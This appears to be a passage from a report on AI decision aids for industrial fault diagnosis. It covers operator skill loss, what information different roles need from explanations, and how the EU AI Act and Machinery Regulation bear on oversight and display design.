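In her 1983 essay "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with operators' competence. Engineers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and they recall knowledge less easily if they seldom need it. An experienced operator who has only monitored for years may be out of practice when something unusual happens, which is when the job needs the most skill.

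Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it by hand, but their successors never acquire those skills. Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because they get the fewest chances to practise.

The essay is an argument about automatic control, not an experiment with decision aids. An aid that only makes suggestions leaves the repair to the operator, so diagnosis is the skill most at risk. Packaging operators deal with a fault every few minutes, so they also seem less likely to lose their skills than control room operators.

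However, practice on common faults may not help with rare ones. Suppose that one stop in 1,000 has a particular cause and the aid recognises this cause 95% of the time. With 48 stops a shift, the operator meets the fault about once every 21 shifts, but has to diagnose it without a correct suggestion only about once every 417 shifts, which is almost two years at 220 shifts a year.

Operators can also get the least technical support when they need it most. Kotriwala and colleagues cite work on process plants that are highly autonomous during stable production but offer very little support during startups, shutdowns and upsets.

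Bainbridge recommended a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical. On a packaging line, the aid could withhold its suggestion at a few harmless stops until the operator enters a diagnosis. If each diagnosis takes an extra minute, three such stops would add three minutes a shift. Managers would also learn how well operators can still diagnose faults without the aid.

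### What operators, technicians and engineers ask

Different people ask different questions about the same fault. Kotriwala and colleagues compare users of diagnostic software by expertise and time pressure. Process engineers have a strong theoretical background and often deal with problems that affect quality or efficiency over a longer period. Operators have to respond quickly, and their expertise depends heavily on experience in the particular plant. Maintenance engineers who plan repairs look further ahead and can judge a prediction about a machine for themselves.

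These comparisons come from the researchers' industrial projects, not from measurements. Applied to a packaging line, they suggest something like this:

| Role | When | Typical question | Useful information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | During the stop | "What should I check or do now?" | Likely causes, the quickest check, failed sensors |
| Maintenance technician | When the operator calls, or before a planned repair | "Which part is failing, and how soon?" | Trends, location, earlier repairs |
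| Process engineer | Days or weeks later | "Why does this keep happening?" | Faults across shifts, products and production steps |

In the yoghurt plant, an operator needed to know that the belt was slippery. A technician might have asked where the cardboard dust collected, and an engineer whether another kind of cardboard would shed less. A single screen showing all of this information would probably suit none of the three.

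The EXPLAIN Project suggests writing requirements as questions that users might ask. It had 15 partners and eight use cases, including power plants, pulp mills and circuit board inspection. Inspection operators needed to know which criterion a product had failed and where the fault appeared in the camera image. The project's guidebook also includes questions about who labelled the training data and when the model was last updated. An inspector can use the fault's location within seconds, but the date of the last update matters mainly to whoever decides whether to keep using the model.

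People in the same role also differ in expertise. According to the guidebook, when an alarm flags an unusual reading, experts will use the explanation to check quickly whether the alarm is meaningful, while less experienced operators will use it as guidance on what to do. The second use is riskier because a novice who cannot judge the explanation is no better protected from a wrong diagnosis than without one, and may feel more certain of the diagnosis.

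Unlike designers, operators often do not think of the model and the method that explains it as separate pieces of software, so a wrong explanation can discredit a correct diagnosis. Misplaced boxes seem to have done this in the chocolate experiment.

### What people say they want

Asking future users what they need is much cheaper than testing their decisions. Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2025), in *User perspectives on AI explainability in aerospace manufacturing*, gave 15 managers from an aerospace company a set of cards, each naming a feature of a decision aid for planning and scheduling. The managers sorted the features by whether they made the aid easier to understand. Six of the 15 features illustrate the range of answers:

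| Feature | Helps | Neutral | Hinders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error messages with guidance | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Consistent outcomes | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Clear interface | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Contextual information on the data | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Transparency of algorithms | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| Technical jargon | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Morandini and colleagues nevertheless describe transparency of algorithms as the highest priority, with a median rank of 2. But the managers ranked the features separately within each group, so this median reflects only the five who had put transparency in the "helps" group. Most of the managers did not think that seeing how the algorithm works would help them.

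The managers also disagreed about whether they needed information about the data. One thought it might be "overloading", while another thought it necessary to understand a decision fully. Both may be right about their own work. All 15 participants were judging a planning tool, and with so few people, the true share of managers who value transparent algorithms could be anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

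Evidence from the EXPLAIN project is closer to fault diagnosis. In one use case, power plant operators evaluated a display that explained unusual sensor readings. They rated seeing each input's importance as the most helpful feature, because it would help them guide a colleague in the field to the problem. Most also found it very helpful to see how a signal should have looked, because their current systems don't show this.

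Operators have a sensible reason for valuing input importance, but it assumes that the highlighted input is near the fault. In the water treatment test, a common version of SHAP located the responsible components no better than chance. Operators looking at a prototype cannot discover such errors unless the evaluation includes faults where the ranking is wrong.

The information people prefer can also be hard for them to understand. The guidebook advises designers to communicate uncertainty, but when participants tried its display for a mining process, some understood the uncertainty band around a prediction better than others. Participants found the overview of sensors more useful than the list of models.

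A questionnaire reproduced in the guidebook shows another limit of opinions. People rate nine statements about an explanation, including "The explanation was complete." An operator who doesn't know that the filling temperature matters may agree, because nothing on the screen appears to be missing, and so give a high score to an explanation that left out the actual cause.

In experiments on decisions, showing people the weights of an apartment price model made them worse at correcting its mistake, and letting people choose how much of an aid's reasoning to see did not improve their decisions. Interviews and surveys are still the best way to find out how people work, which words they use and whether they would open the aid at all. But to test whether a display improves diagnosis, designers have to give people faults to diagnose, including some for which the aid makes a wrong suggestion.

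### What to show at once

At an ordinary reading speed of four words a second, a 20-word message takes five seconds to read and a 150-word explanation takes 38. Reading the long version at all 48 stops would take operators half an hour every shift. Kotriwala and colleagues name two delays that matter when choosing an explanation method: the time the software takes to create the explanation and the time the user takes to understand it. In 2021 they knew of only one publication on explainable AI that had measured how long users take.

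One way to shorten an explanation is to explain a contrast. According to Haid, Lang and Fottner in *Explaining algorithmic decisions*, a good explanation gives only one or two causes and says why one thing happened and not another. Their application assigns logistics workers to shifts, but the advice is easy to apply to fault diagnosis. An aid could display, "Soiled belt more likely than lost vacuum, because suction is normal." The operator then sees the evidence for the suggestion and which alternative the aid compared it with.

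Filtering out inputs with little impact, as the EXPLAIN Project recommends, can hide sensor faults. If the motor current sensor fails and the software substitutes the average current, that input's contribution is exactly zero. The filter would then remove the reading the operator most needs to know about. Sensor faults and missing data should therefore stay on the screen whatever their contribution.

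A better criterion is whether the information could change what the operator does during this stop.

| Where | What | Why there |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen at once | Likely causes, the quickest useful check, failed sensors, a missing factor that matters today | It can change the next action |
| On request | Contributions, trends, similar cases | It helps when a check fails or the fault returns |
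| In training and documentation | How the method works, its accuracy for each product, the full list of limits | It rarely changes between stops |

Information may have to move between these places. For example, the aid's accuracy on caramel belongs in training for most of the year, but it should appear on the screen on the day the line switches to caramel.

The power plant operators in the EXPLAIN project preferred to open the display on demand rather than keep it always visible. That suits explanations better than warnings, because operators who don't doubt a diagnosis have no reason to open the display. Suppose a warning would let operators correct four wrong diagnoses in 100 stops. If they open the display at a quarter of all stops, without knowing which diagnoses are wrong, they will see only one of the four warnings on average.

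A decision aid could also give spoken messages, which would let an operator keep watching the machine if the hall is quiet enough. Kotriwala and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes divided their attention better between something they saw and something they heard than between two things they saw.

### Which aids count as high-risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its strictest rules for high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* narrowed the high-risk category and postponed its rules.

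An industrial aid can be high-risk in two main ways. It may be a safety component of a product that needs an independent safety assessment under certain EU product laws, or it may serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the act. The annex includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

A component is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amended act excludes systems used solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, convenience or quality control, where these uses have nothing to do with safety. Many fault-diagnosis aids fit this description. On a chocolate production line, for example, the worst result of wiping the wrong belt is more broken chocolate.

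| AI system | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Suggests cleaning a conveyor belt | Not high-risk |
| Decides whether a packaging machine's guard may open during a jam | Safety component, regulated mainly through machinery law |
| Prevents dangerous pressure in a gas supply network | High-risk under Annex III |
| Evaluates operators by how they handle faults | High-risk under Annex III, as a system that evaluates workers |

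The exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a message that a container is empty is more than simple assistance if the container holds hot acid and somebody is about to open it. The manufacturer has to consider what people will do with a wrong message as well as what the aid is for.

The last row of the table matters for operators judged on downtime. A simple counter of downtime minutes is not AI, but an AI system that a plant uses to monitor and evaluate how each operator deals with faults can be high-risk, even though the diagnostic aid is not.

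The rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. A model already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the manufacturer may keep selling new units. Among exempt systems, only those for public authorities have a final deadline to comply, in August 2030.

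### What Articles 13, 14 and 26 require

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops the aid, from the deployer, which here is the plant. The 2026 amendments did not change the three articles most relevant to oversight.

| Article | Main duties | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 13, provider | Make the system transparent enough for the plant to interpret and use its output. Supply instructions on its purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances known to affect it, and where appropriate its input data | Whether any of this appears on the operator's screen |
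| 14, provider | Enable the people in charge to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system | Which displays or controls achieve this |
| 26, deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Monitor the system, report risks and inform workers before using it | How much time people get and how the plant judges their work |

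Article 13 could cover the filling temperature, because a provider that knows the temperature affects accuracy has to say so in the instructions. But the instructions go to the plant, and a single sentence deep in them may well be enough to comply. The article does not require a list of contributions for each diagnosis.

Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Making people aware of it is a modest measure, given that many students in the space capsule experiment looked at readings that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and still accepted it.

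The articles explicitly cover information, competence, authority and reporting. They do not mention time to check the aid's output, although "support" in Article 26 could include it. A plant could therefore give a trained operator full authority to override the aid, but set a downtime target that discourages its use.

The law requires much less of an ordinary diagnostic aid. Article 4 covers AI systems in general and requires providers and plants to support their staff's AI literacy. Since July 2026, it has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level. If the aid is a chatbot, its provider must also make sure operators know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Neither rule requires the aid to show its data, weights or gaps.

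### Machinery law and security guidance

The 2026 amendments also moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply directly. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational risk organisation, manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act for an AI safety component in a machine. The change does not cover pressure equipment, so an AI safety component in a pressure vessel can still fall fully under the act.

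For machines, the European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act articles it has to reflect include 13 and 14, so manufacturers of AI safety components will face rules on transparency and oversight. They do not include Article 26, which requires the plant to provide competent people with authority. General workplace law still requires employers to train workers to use equipment safely.

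The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It already contains several rules that affect displays and diagnosis:

- Information needed to control a machine must be unambiguous and easy to understand, and there must not be so much of it that it overloads the operator.
- Automated machines must have a connection for diagnostic equipment.
- Instructions must explain what to do after a breakdown and how to clear a likely blockage safely.
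- Where relevant, a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must communicate what it is going to do and why.

The rule on self-evolving machines comes closest to requiring an explanation, but it concerns the machine's own planned actions. It could apply to a machine that slows its conveyor after diagnosing a fault. An aid that only recommends cleaning the belt has no planned actions, and software that a plant buys separately may not count as machinery. The rule against overload does apply to the control panel of an ordinary packaging machine, but the manufacturer decides how much information is too much.

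The most relevant official text outside the EU is a set of advisory principles for using AI securely in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies from other countries published the principles in December 2025. The agencies advise plants to understand the risks of AI, consider whether it suits the particular use, set up rules for governing and testing it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

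The agencies share Bainbridge's concern that people who depend on automation may lose the skills they need when it fails, and they want people to remain responsible for safety. Their advice covers plants whose aids would fall outside the EU's high-risk rules, but it is not binding and does not specify what a diagnostic screen should contain. A plant that wants the screen to show failed sensors and missing factors will have to ask for this when it buys the aid.
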